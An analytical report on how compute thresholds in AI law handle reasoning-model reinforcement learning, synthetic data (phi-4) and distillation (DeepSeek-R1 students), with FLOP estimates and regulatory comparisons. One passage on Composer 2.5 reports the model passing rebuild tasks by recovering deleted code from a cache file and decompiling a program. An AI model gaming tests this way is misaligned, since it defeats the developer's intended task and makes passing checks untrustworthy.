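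Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, using an S-shaped curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's models against their training compute. For GPQA Diamond, the estimate is about nine times as much as GPT-4o received. If GPT-4o took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, o1 performed on this test like a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though o1's actual total would have been at most about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

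The factor of nine is uncertain and applies to one test. Epoch's estimates for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value around 10. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed almost no gain from reasoning. Reasoning improved results greatly in mathematics, but only slightly in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. A law therefore could not use a single multiplier to convert reinforcement learning into an equivalent amount of pre-training.

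Some critics of compute thresholds took o1 as proof that the idea had failed. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, would probably not have covered o1-preview or the smaller o1-mini. That is likely true, but if the figures above are roughly right, the bill would not have covered GPT-4o either, because its pre-training used about a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Reasoning training considerably strengthened a model that was already below the threshold. In Europe, where the threshold is close to GPT-4o's estimated total, pre-training alone would have brought both GPT-4o and o1 to the threshold or near it.

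### What training added and what longer answers added

A reasoning model scores higher partly because it has learned better methods and partly because it writes much more before it answers. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8 per cent, while GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7 per cent.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, attributes most of the gain to longer reasoning. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic probably built it from. The reasoning model is only a little better at the same number of tokens, but it can make good use of about 30 times as many.

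Epoch AI analyses the same pair of models and finds a roughly even split. It measures the contribution of training by switching off the newer model's extended reasoning, but the newer model still writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Some of the gain Epoch credits to training is therefore also an effect of longer output, which helps reconcile the two results. Both analyses assume that the two models share a base, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

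Using more computation per question helps much less when a model hasn't been trained to reason at length. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. Separate attempts can't correct one another, whereas a model that reasons at length can find a mistake and go back. The gains from training and from longer reasoning depend on each other, so any percentage split between them is somewhat artificial. Reinforcement learning gave the models the ability to use more computation, which they do after training, each time someone asks a question.

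Legal counts of training compute leave out the computation a model uses to produce answers after training, as they would leave out AlphaGo Zero's search during play. If R1 writes 8,793 tokens, the forward passes take about 2 × 37 billion × 8,793, or 6.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, not counting attention. About five billion such answers would use as much computation as V3-Base's pre-training. The same forward passes would have counted towards the total if they had been run as rollouts during training.

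This is reasonable because nobody knows before release how much a model will be used, and a total of all computation after release would mainly measure popularity. A model that answered ten billion simple questions would have a higher total than one that spent a week on a single dangerous question. Computation per answer is more closely related to ability, but developers and users can change it from one question to the next, so it makes more sense to specify it in capability tests. A test that allows the model 1,000 tokens may miss abilities that appear at 60,000.

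Ord also compares the two uses of computation, based on OpenAI's charts for o1. A hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised AIME scores from about 20 to 80 per cent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised them only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, the rise from 20 to 80 would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The charts cover one company's models and mostly one kind of test, but they help explain why a small share of computation could bring such large gains. The first reasoning models used little reinforcement learning compared with pre-training, and when each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points, going from 0.01 to 1 per cent of pre-training computation brings as much improvement as going from 1 to 100 per cent.

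### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or makes it succeed nearly every time on problems it could already solve occasionally.

To tell these apart, researchers let the model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is about 99.4 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶). If training raises the success rate per attempt to 90 per cent, the single-attempt score rises greatly, even though the base model could already solve the problem.

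Yue and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given many attempts. They concluded that the training had made good lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones, and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

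The way R1-Zero learned makes this plausible. It trained only on its own answers, and it learned nothing from a question if all 16 of its attempts failed. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 contains a right answer less than 2 per cent of the time. AlphaGo Zero had a search procedure that found better moves than its network would have chosen, but R1-Zero had nothing comparable. Guo and colleagues also say that V3-Base's training text contained a lot of mathematics, code and worked reasoning, so the model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. In the same paper, they also describe new reasoning strategies emerging during training, so they don't wholly take one side.

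The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training runs they examined were too short or too narrow. A model that masters moderately hard problems may begin to succeed occasionally on harder ones, and training can then reinforce those successes. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The trained model solved some problems on which the starting model had failed in every attempt. But the starting model was small and had already learned to reason by imitating R1, so the result may not hold for a large base model like V3.

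The many-attempts test also has a weakness. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random 1,000 times per problem would get the right answer at least once on about 63 per cent of problems. A base model's success after hundreds of attempts can therefore reflect luck as well as reasoning, unless someone also checks its reasoning.

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ability reliable, pre-training compute still indicates roughly what a model could be brought to do, and a threshold based on it would pick out the right base models. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues fit this view, because the loss after pre-training predicted the results of reinforcement learning. If longer reinforcement learning creates new ability, pre-training compute does not limit what a model can learn to do, and a model well below the threshold could keep gaining abilities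 with little increase in its total compute.

Even on the first view, more reliability can mean more risk. Someone who can easily check each answer could get the same results from the base model by asking hundreds of times. Repeated asking doesn't work for a task with many steps and no check until the end. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task about 1 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. For such tasks, dependable success is in practice a new capability, even if the base model could in principle succeed occasionally.

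Evidence from 2026 confirms that the gains were large but does not settle whether reinforcement learning created new abilities or made existing ones more reliable. In April, a report from Epoch AI found strong evidence that AI progress had recently sped up on three of four measures of capability, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Such measures record how often models succeed under ordinary conditions, so they would rise the same way in either case.

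## Grok 4, GPT-5 and Composer: when reinforcement learning is a large share

Reinforcement learning took only about 1 or 2 per cent of the computation used to train R1-Zero. Within six months of R1's release, another developer claimed to have used reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training, and in 2026 a third reported that its own further training had taken several times as much computation as training the base model. When reinforcement learning takes such a large share, it matters much more whether its computation adds capability as reliably as pre-training does, and whether anyone can count that computation accurately.

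### How large the share has become

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. In the announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company said it had run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, that was ten times the reinforcement learning compute used for Grok 3. xAI had also extended its problems with checkable answers from mostly mathematics and code to many more fields.

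xAI gave no number of operations, and "scale" could mean operations or chip time. Chips reach a much lower share of their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. If both stages took the same chip time, at 10 and 40 per cent utilisation respectively, reinforcement learning performed a quarter as many operations as pre-training. Its share of the total would then be a fifth instead of a half.

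The clearest figures come from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains its own programming models, called Composer. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it trained Composer 1.5 from the same base model as Composer 1 with 20 times as much reinforcement learning, and that post-training took more compute than the base model's pre-training. If post-training was nearly all reinforcement learning and only just exceeded pre-training, reinforcement learning for Composer 1 took about 5 per cent as much compute as pre-training. Cursor released the two models a few months apart.

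Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes a Cursor vice-president, Lee Robinson, as saying that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor says its own training made up 85 per cent of the compute in Composer 2.5. For both models, Cursor's share is an upper limit on the share of reinforcement learning, because Cursor also continued pre-training the base model on data with a lot of code.

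| Model | Released | Disclosure about later training |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Post-training exceeded pre-training |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | About 75% of the total, including continued pre-training |
| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 85% of the total, including continued pre-training |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | No share given |

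Cursor doesn't publish a number of operations either, but Kimi K2.5's design allows a rough estimate. The model uses about 32 billion parameters per token and learned from roughly 30 trillion tokens, including those used for its predecessor, K2:

- 6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the base model's training compute is a quarter of Composer 2's total, that total is about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it is 15 per cent of Composer 2.5's, that total is about 3.8 × 10²⁵. The base model is below the European threshold of 10²⁵, so Cursor's later training would have taken both models over it. Composer 2.5 would still be over the threshold, at about 1.4 × 10²⁵, even if Cursor's percentages refer to chip time and its own training performed only a quarter as many operations per chip-hour as pre-training.

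Cursor also added far more than a third of the original computation, so it would count as the provider of the modified model under the European Commission's criterion. The Act's strictest duties would still depend on whether a model specialised in programming is general-purpose. Both models would be well below the American threshold of 10²⁶.

### Whether tenfold growth continued

In 2025 Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. That pace couldn't last, because reinforcement learning was growing from almost nothing. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025), Epoch AI expected it to continue for not much more than a year.

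If reinforcement learning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9 per cent. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the developer needs a much larger cluster or a much longer run.

The 2026 disclosures suggest that growth has slowed. Reinforcement learning that began at 1 per cent of pre-training compute in September 2024 and grew tenfold every four months would have equalled pre-training by May 2025, shortly before Grok 4. By May 2026 it would have used a thousand times the compute of the original pre-training. Composer 2.5's additional training used less than six times the compute of its base model. Composer 2 and 2.5 share a base model, so their percentages also show how fast Cursor's own training grew, from about 3 to 5.7 times the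 base model's compute in two months. Tenfold growth every four months would have more than tripled it in that time.

Two models from one company can't establish an industry trend, and the largest developers disclose less. *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026), from SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division that now makes the Grok models, describes reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of tasks across tens of thousands of chips, but doesn't compare it with pre-training.

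### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A developer can also do much more reinforcement learning while using less training compute in total. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

One reason is that developers had spent little on post-training. In Epoch's illustration, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the newer reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with $20 million of pre-training to the same overall performance, which would cut the total training cost from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch based the tenfold saving in pre-training on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark, but OpenAI could evidently gain more by improving post-training than by repeating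 GPT-4.5's large pre-training run.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the training tasks and the spare compute to experiment on such a large model. Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, who believes OpenAI was disappointed that GPT-4.5 coded worse than a smaller Claude model.

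The two totals are uncertain. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a table of large models, with low precision. It appears to have inferred that figure from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Such an estimate is a poor test of whether computation tracks capability, because it assumes that the two are related. A separate Epoch AI estimate is based on hardware, with 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, those ranges give about 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly two to nine times the figure in the table.

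The table has no entry for GPT-5, but Epoch says that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, which the table lists as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-5 fits that pattern, it used less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It probably still exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, since the table lists GPT-4o, from 2024, at 3.8 × 10²⁵.

A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would therefore have put GPT-4.5, the weaker one, first. In Europe this would matter little, because both models would probably exceed the threshold and receive the same scrutiny. The American threshold of 10²⁶ could cover only the weaker model, because on the hardware estimate GPT-4.5 exceeds it and GPT-5 may not.

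Official totals might differ from Epoch's estimates, which leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. The European count includes that compute if the data are private. If GPT-5 used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP excluding synthetic data generation, it would need another 7 × 10²⁵ to reach the bottom of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5. A 400-billion-parameter model could generate nearly 90 trillion tokens with that much compute, so synthetic data could narrow the gap between the two models, but closing it would take an extraordinary amount.

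Epoch expected OpenAI's next main model to use more computation than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned to apply the new methods to larger models. The reversal, in which capability rose as total computation fell, may therefore be typical of periods when developers are still working out a new technique on smaller models.

### Whether more reinforcement learning buys more ability

Developers report that the gains continue at larger scales. xAI describes "smooth performance gains" during Grok 4's training, and Cursor found that Composer 1.5 kept improving on an internal test of real programming problems. Neither company published enough detail for outsiders to test whether the gains were predictable.

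The largest open study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, in which Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours. They trained mainly a language model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured how often its answers were right on similar problems that they had held back. An S-shaped curve described the results:

- R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

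R is the success rate after an amount of computation C, and R₀ is the starting rate. A is the ceiling the model approaches, M is the computation at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent, its ceiling is 60 per cent, and B is 1. It reaches 40 per cent when C equals M, about 56 per cent at ten times that amount, and just under 60 per cent at a hundred times. The last tenfold increase adds only about 3 percentage points but accounts for 90 per cent of the operations.

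Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices from their experiments into a method called ScaleRL and used it for one run of 100,000 chip-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted performance in the second half. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted performance up to 45,000. Assuming the usual utilisation for reinforcement learning, the longest run took about 5 × 10²² to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, at most a fiftieth of the European threshold. The study therefore supports forecasting the rest of a run from its beginning, but it can't show that the curve holds at the scale of Grok 4.

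Some choices changed the ceiling. Calculating the network's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52 to 61 per cent, with very little extra computation. Changing the update formula, using larger batches and permitting longer answers also changed the ceiling, though longer answers slowed progress at first. Other choices, including the order of the problems and how training averaged and normalised the scores, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

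The base model mattered too. The larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with about a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Similarly, Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the loss of Cursor's commercial model in continued pre-training improved the results of reinforcement learning. This agrees with the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, although here the later training used most of the compute.

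The supply of suitable problems can also limit progress. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model eventually solved most of its training problems and could learn little more from them. Cursor therefore chose and created harder ones during the run, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's own tests pass.

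The model sometimes passed those tests by finding traces of the deleted code. Once it worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered part of a deleted function from it. Another time it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. Computing operations used in such attempts count towards a legal total like any others, although the training may reward a different skill from the one the developer wanted.

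### How much a model learns per operation

Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is an inherently inefficient way to use computation because it gives the model so little information in return. In pre-training, the model learns from every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one can provide up to about 17 bits of information, though the real figure is a few bits at most because a trained model already predicts most text well. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scoring, the model receives at most one bit for a whole rollout.

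A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. It yields a full bit on average only if the model succeeds about half the time. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average is 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure. Ord estimated that moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The reduction grows as developers train models on longer tasks.

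One reply is that the information from reinforcement learning may be more useful than the information from pre-training. Much of what a model learns from predicting the next token concerns wording or incidental facts, while a score shows whether a whole line of reasoning worked. A little of this information can be enough if the base model already has the skill and mainly needs to use it more reliably. This is consistent with R1-Zero, which improved greatly with little compute, and with Epoch's judgment that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute in the first reasoning models.

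Developers can also get more than one bit from a rollout. Cursor did this for Composer 2.5, whose rollouts could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and calculated how the hint changed the model's probabilities for the next tokens. It then trained the model to move towards the probabilities it had with the hint, but without showing it the hint. The model thus received a detailed correction where it went wrong, as well as a score for the whole attempt. Ord's limit of one bit applies to right-or-wrong scoring, not to this method.

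These replies weaken Ord's argument, but the resources that reinforcement learning needs are still a problem. Detailed feedback requires a person or another model to identify the mistake, and the early gains came when reinforcement learning used little compute relative to pre-training. The ScaleRL curves also flatten as the model approaches its ceiling.

As reinforcement learning's share of training compute grows, a compute threshold is likely to go from understating its contribution to capability to overstating it. When reinforcement learning is 1 per cent of the total, the compute count may greatly understate that contribution, as it did with R1. When a developer multiplies an already large amount of reinforcement learning by ten, the total rises sharply but capability may rise only a little. Composer 2.5 could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and still be less capable than a model whose training divided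 the same total more evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning. No published experiment compares two such models at that scale.

### Measuring a large reinforcement learning run

Pre-training usually runs on one cluster for a known period. In large-scale reinforcement learning, some chips generate rollouts while others update the model, and the two groups need not be in the same place. SpaceXAI says that Grok 4.5's rollouts could run for many hours while learning continued. A regulator who checked only the chips updating the model would miss the compute used to generate rollouts, just as they would have missed the compute used for AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. Chips that serve customers could also generate some of the rollouts.

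Low utilisation makes compute estimates based on hardware much less certain. Over 60 days, 10,000 H100 chips would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 5 per cent utilisation and about 1.04 × 10²⁵ at 20 per cent, so a model trained on them could fall well below the European threshold or exceed it. A fourfold error in measuring reinforcement learning hardly mattered when it was 1 per cent of total compute, but at 75 per cent the error would far exceed the Commission's 30 per cent margin.

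The developer can estimate compute more accurately by logging tokens, but it has to include the tokens a programming agent reads as well as those it writes. The model needs forward passes for the files, error messages and test results it reads. The usual formula also leaves out part of the attention computation, which may no longer be negligible in rollouts of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Running the agent's code takes computation on ordinary processors, and the European guidelines don't specify whether that counts.

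Developers also use other models to grade attempts and build problems for a training run. SpaceXAI used models to grade some of Grok 4.5's attempts, and Cursor, which trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, says a distributed system of agents built the training problems. The European count exempts the computation used to train a reward model, but the computation used to run it should count. Computation used to write private tasks arguably counts as generating synthetic data. It is less clear how to treat the computation used by an agent that sets up the software for a task, or by one that tests a thousand tasks and rejects most of them. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2, for which Moonshot used models to create whole training environments, including tools, tasks and grading criteria.

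Continuous training has no single final run whose size the developer could estimate in advance. Cursor, for example, has put versions of Composer into use, treated users' reactions as rewards, and released improved versions several times a day. The European count adds the compute for such updates to the original total, so the provider would have to keep a running count and notify the Commission when it crossed the threshold, possibly months after release.

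The rollouts in this arrangement are also answers to paying customers. Legal counts normally exclude computation used to serve a model, but here the same forward passes also supply its training data. Under the Commission's general rule, they should count because they contribute to capability. A developer could reply that it would have run them anyway, and could point out that recital 111 refers to computation before deployment.

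The extra compute may add up slowly. If a model with 32 billion active parameters generated and trained on 100 billion tokens a day, at 8 operations per parameter per token, it would use about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP daily and take more than a year to add 10²⁵ FLOP. Over a few months, counting customer rollouts would therefore matter mainly for a model already close to the threshold, even if the frequent updates had changed its abilities considerably.

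## Synthetic data and distillation: phi-4 and the students of DeepSeek-R1

In reinforcement learning, a model generates most of its own training data, whereas with synthetic data and distillation the data come from another model, which may be much larger and may belong to another company. Microsoft trained its small model phi-4 largely on text written by other models, and phi-4 beat its main teacher on graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek used answers from R1 to turn six existing open models into strong reasoners, with so little extra training that it adds almost nothing to the compute counted toward a legal threshold.

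### Three costs and who can measure them

Erben and colleagues divide the compute behind synthetic data into training the generator, running it to produce the data, and training the new model on that data. Human-written text requires only the last of these.

A developer that owns the generator can measure all three, but one that pays to use another company's closed model can measure only the third. It knows how many tokens it bought, but usually not how many parameters the model used for each, and the other company holds the hardware records. Suppose a developer buys 100 billion tokens and guesses that the generator has 200 billion active parameters, which gives 4 × 10²² FLOP. If the true size is anywhere between 50 and 800 billion, the compute used to generate the tokens is between 10²² and 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer has no figure for the compute used to train the generator unless the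 owner publishes one or an outsider estimates it.

Compute is easier to work out when the teacher is an open model. DeepSeek published R1's parameter count and the amount of text it was trained on, so anyone who uses R1 to generate training data can calculate the compute this takes and estimate the compute used to train R1.

### How Microsoft made phi-4's data

*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes about 50 types of synthetic dataset used to train phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. Most began with "seeds", passages from web pages, books and code that the researchers chose for their reasoning. A model rewrote these as exercises, discussions or worked solutions, then criticised its drafts and revised them. For programming, a model read existing code and wrote an instruction that could have produced it. Microsoft kept the pair only if code regenerated from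 the instruction closely matched the original.

The researchers also collected questions from websites and had a model answer each one several times. They dropped a question if all the answers agreed, because it was too easy, or if the answers were entirely inconsistent, because it was too hard or ambiguous. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct. Generating all these drafts, critiques and repeated answers took forward passes, and many of the outputs never entered the training data.

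Abdin and colleagues argue that a model learns more easily from model-written text than from human writing. A person may start a written solution to a mathematics problem with the answer, which a model can't predict before seeing the working. A model writes each token from the ones before it, so its solutions contain fewer steps that are hard to predict from the preceding text.

| Source of phi-4's pre-training data | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Times used |
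|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, papers and other acquired text | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Models therefore generated at least 55 per cent of phi-4's training text, counting repeats. The repetition was deliberate. In tests on smaller models, training on the same synthetic text 12 times gave better results than training on it 4 times and making up the difference with fresh web pages.

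### What the data cost and what they bought

Phi-4's pre-training covered about 10 trillion tokens:

- 6 × 14 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, reports that training used 1,920 H100 chips for 21 days. The two figures agree if the chips ran at about 24 per cent of peak speed, which is within the usual range.

Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data took 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 25 per cent of the pre-training budget, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator. It doesn't show how it reached that figure, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size. The estimate would be right if the generator had 180 billion active parameters and wrote only the 580 billion synthetic and rewritten tokens. It would also be right if the generator had 60 billion active parameters and wrote three times as many tokens, of which Microsoft discarded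 two-thirds. If the generator had 180 billion active parameters and Microsoft discarded two-thirds of its output, the share would be 75 per cent of the pre-training budget.

Microsoft reduced the compute needed to generate phi-4's synthetic data by training on the same text repeatedly. If phi-4 had trained on each synthetic token only once, the 180-billion-parameter generator would have had to produce about 5.5 trillion tokens. That would have taken 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the compute used for pre-training. Even with this reuse, Epoch considers phi-4 an extreme case, because few models have trained on such a large share of synthetic text.

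The resulting model was strong at reasoning but weak at recalling facts. Phi-4 scored 56.1 per cent on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, against 50.6 for GPT-4o, and 80.4 against 74.6 on the MATH competition problems. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it scored 3.0 per cent against GPT-4o's 39.4. Phi-4 did better than GPT-4o on only 2 of the 13 benchmarks that Abdin and colleagues list. But on many reasoning tests it matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 45 times as much pre-training compute.

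Phi-4 also did better than much larger models on American school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after Microsoft had finished collecting its data, so leaked test questions probably don't explain the mathematics scores.

In one set of phi-4 experiments, the researchers separated the effect of data from that of compute by training each model on a trillion tokens and changing only the mixture. Compared with the final recipe, an even split between synthetic text, rewritten pages and web pages lowered the MATH score by 5.4 points, and a mixture heavier in synthetic text raised it by 4.0. These two runs differed by more than 9 points at the same training compute. A separate model trained on no ordinary web pages scored 12 points higher than phi-4's predecessor on programming but almost 15 points lower on trivia.

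### Kimi K2's generated environments

Phi-4's synthetic data were text, whereas Moonshot used models to generate whole environments in which Kimi K2, an open model released in 2025, could practise. According to the K2 technical report, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real software tools and invented over 20,000 others. Models then wrote tasks that needed those tools, along with criteria for success. For each attempt, one model played the user, another simulated the tools' replies, and a judge decided whether the attempt was good enough to keep.

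Creating the environments takes little compute. If Moonshot had generated 20,000 tasks at 50,000 tokens each with a model of K2's size, it would have used about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with about 3 × 10²⁴ for K2's pre-training. Developers can also reuse an environment for any number of attempts and models.

The simulated replies are harder to classify. They depend on what the model has just done, so if that model is the one being trained, the test that Erben and colleagues propose would count them but not the reusable environment. The European Commission's general rule would count both if they stay private. Under either rule, one could infer little from the total about what the model had practised, which matters more here than the number of operations.

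### The students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models on about 800,000 examples it had made while training R1. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and had 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters (*AraReasoner*, 2025). The other two were Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. The students received no reinforcement learning and learned only by imitating written answers, most of which came from an intermediate version of R1.

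The last column below gives each student's approximate total training compute under the European rules. Almost all of it comes from pre-training the model DeepSeek started from. The estimates use assumed pre-training token counts of 18 trillion for the Qwen models and 15 trillion for the Llama models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Training compute without the teacher's (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
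| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 7 × 10²³ |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 8 × 10²³ |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |

The smallest student scored three times GPT-4o's 9.3 per cent on the AIME, a mathematics competition. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 200 times this student's total.

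DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME, against 72.6 for the student, which did better because it could copy good solutions that R1 had already found. The reinforcement learning run probably also took more computation. With R1-Zero's batch size and answers of 5,000 tokens, it would have needed about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, while fine-tuning the student took about 1.5 × 10²¹.

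DeepSeek's conclusion that small models might not reach the same level through reinforcement learning alone looks too pessimistic. In March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, and reported an AIME score close to R1's. Imitation takes little compute, but it is apparently not the only way to reach that level.

### One student, with and without its teacher

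The smallest student shows how much depends on where the count stops. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens if they average 5,000 tokens each. Two passes through them make 8 billion training tokens:

- fine-tuning the student: 6 × 1.54 billion × 8 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Generating 4 billion tokens with R1 takes 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion, or about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. DeepSeek's records show that it used 5,000 chip-hours to create the data, which at the usual 5 to 20 per cent utilisation gives a higher figure of 0.9 to 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Discarded answers would explain the gap. Even the low end is 12 times the compute used to train the student.

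| What the count includes | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Also generating the examples | about 2 × 10²¹ |
| Also pre-training the Qwen model | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Also training R1 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |

Adding R1's training compute multiplies the student's cumulative total by about 21, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. R1's training used more than four and a half orders of magnitude more compute than the fine-tuning alone. Including R1 raises the total by a smaller factor for larger students, because their own pre-training used more compute. For the 32-billion-parameter student, it only doubles the total.

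None of the six would clearly cross the European threshold, because R1 is below it. The largest comes closest, rising from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to about 9.7 × 10²⁴. Phi-4 is different because its teacher was much bigger. Its European total is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ with data generation and a short later training stage, and about 3.9 × 10²⁵ if GPT-4o's training is also counted. Whether phi-4 counts as a small model or as one of the largest of its time therefore depends on whether its teacher's training is included.

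### The European rules applied to both

Under the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), Microsoft would count the forward passes used to generate phi-4's private data, but not the compute used to train GPT-4o. If Microsoft published the data, the total would fall by about a fifth, to 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Phi-4's legal position would not change, because both totals are between 10²³ FLOP, the level at which a model probably counts as general-purpose, and 10²⁵ FLOP. For a model with the same ratio of generation compute to training compute, publishing the data would change its legal position only if training took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

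Publication makes even less difference for R1's students, because generating the answers accounts for about 1 per cent of the smallest student's total compute. Other developers have published large sets of R1's answers, including one from Hugging Face's Open R1 project that covers 220,000 mathematics problems. A company that trains on that set does not count the compute used to generate the answers. Publication matters most when a student learns from a huge amount of text written by a large teacher, because running the teacher can then make up over 90 per cent of the total.

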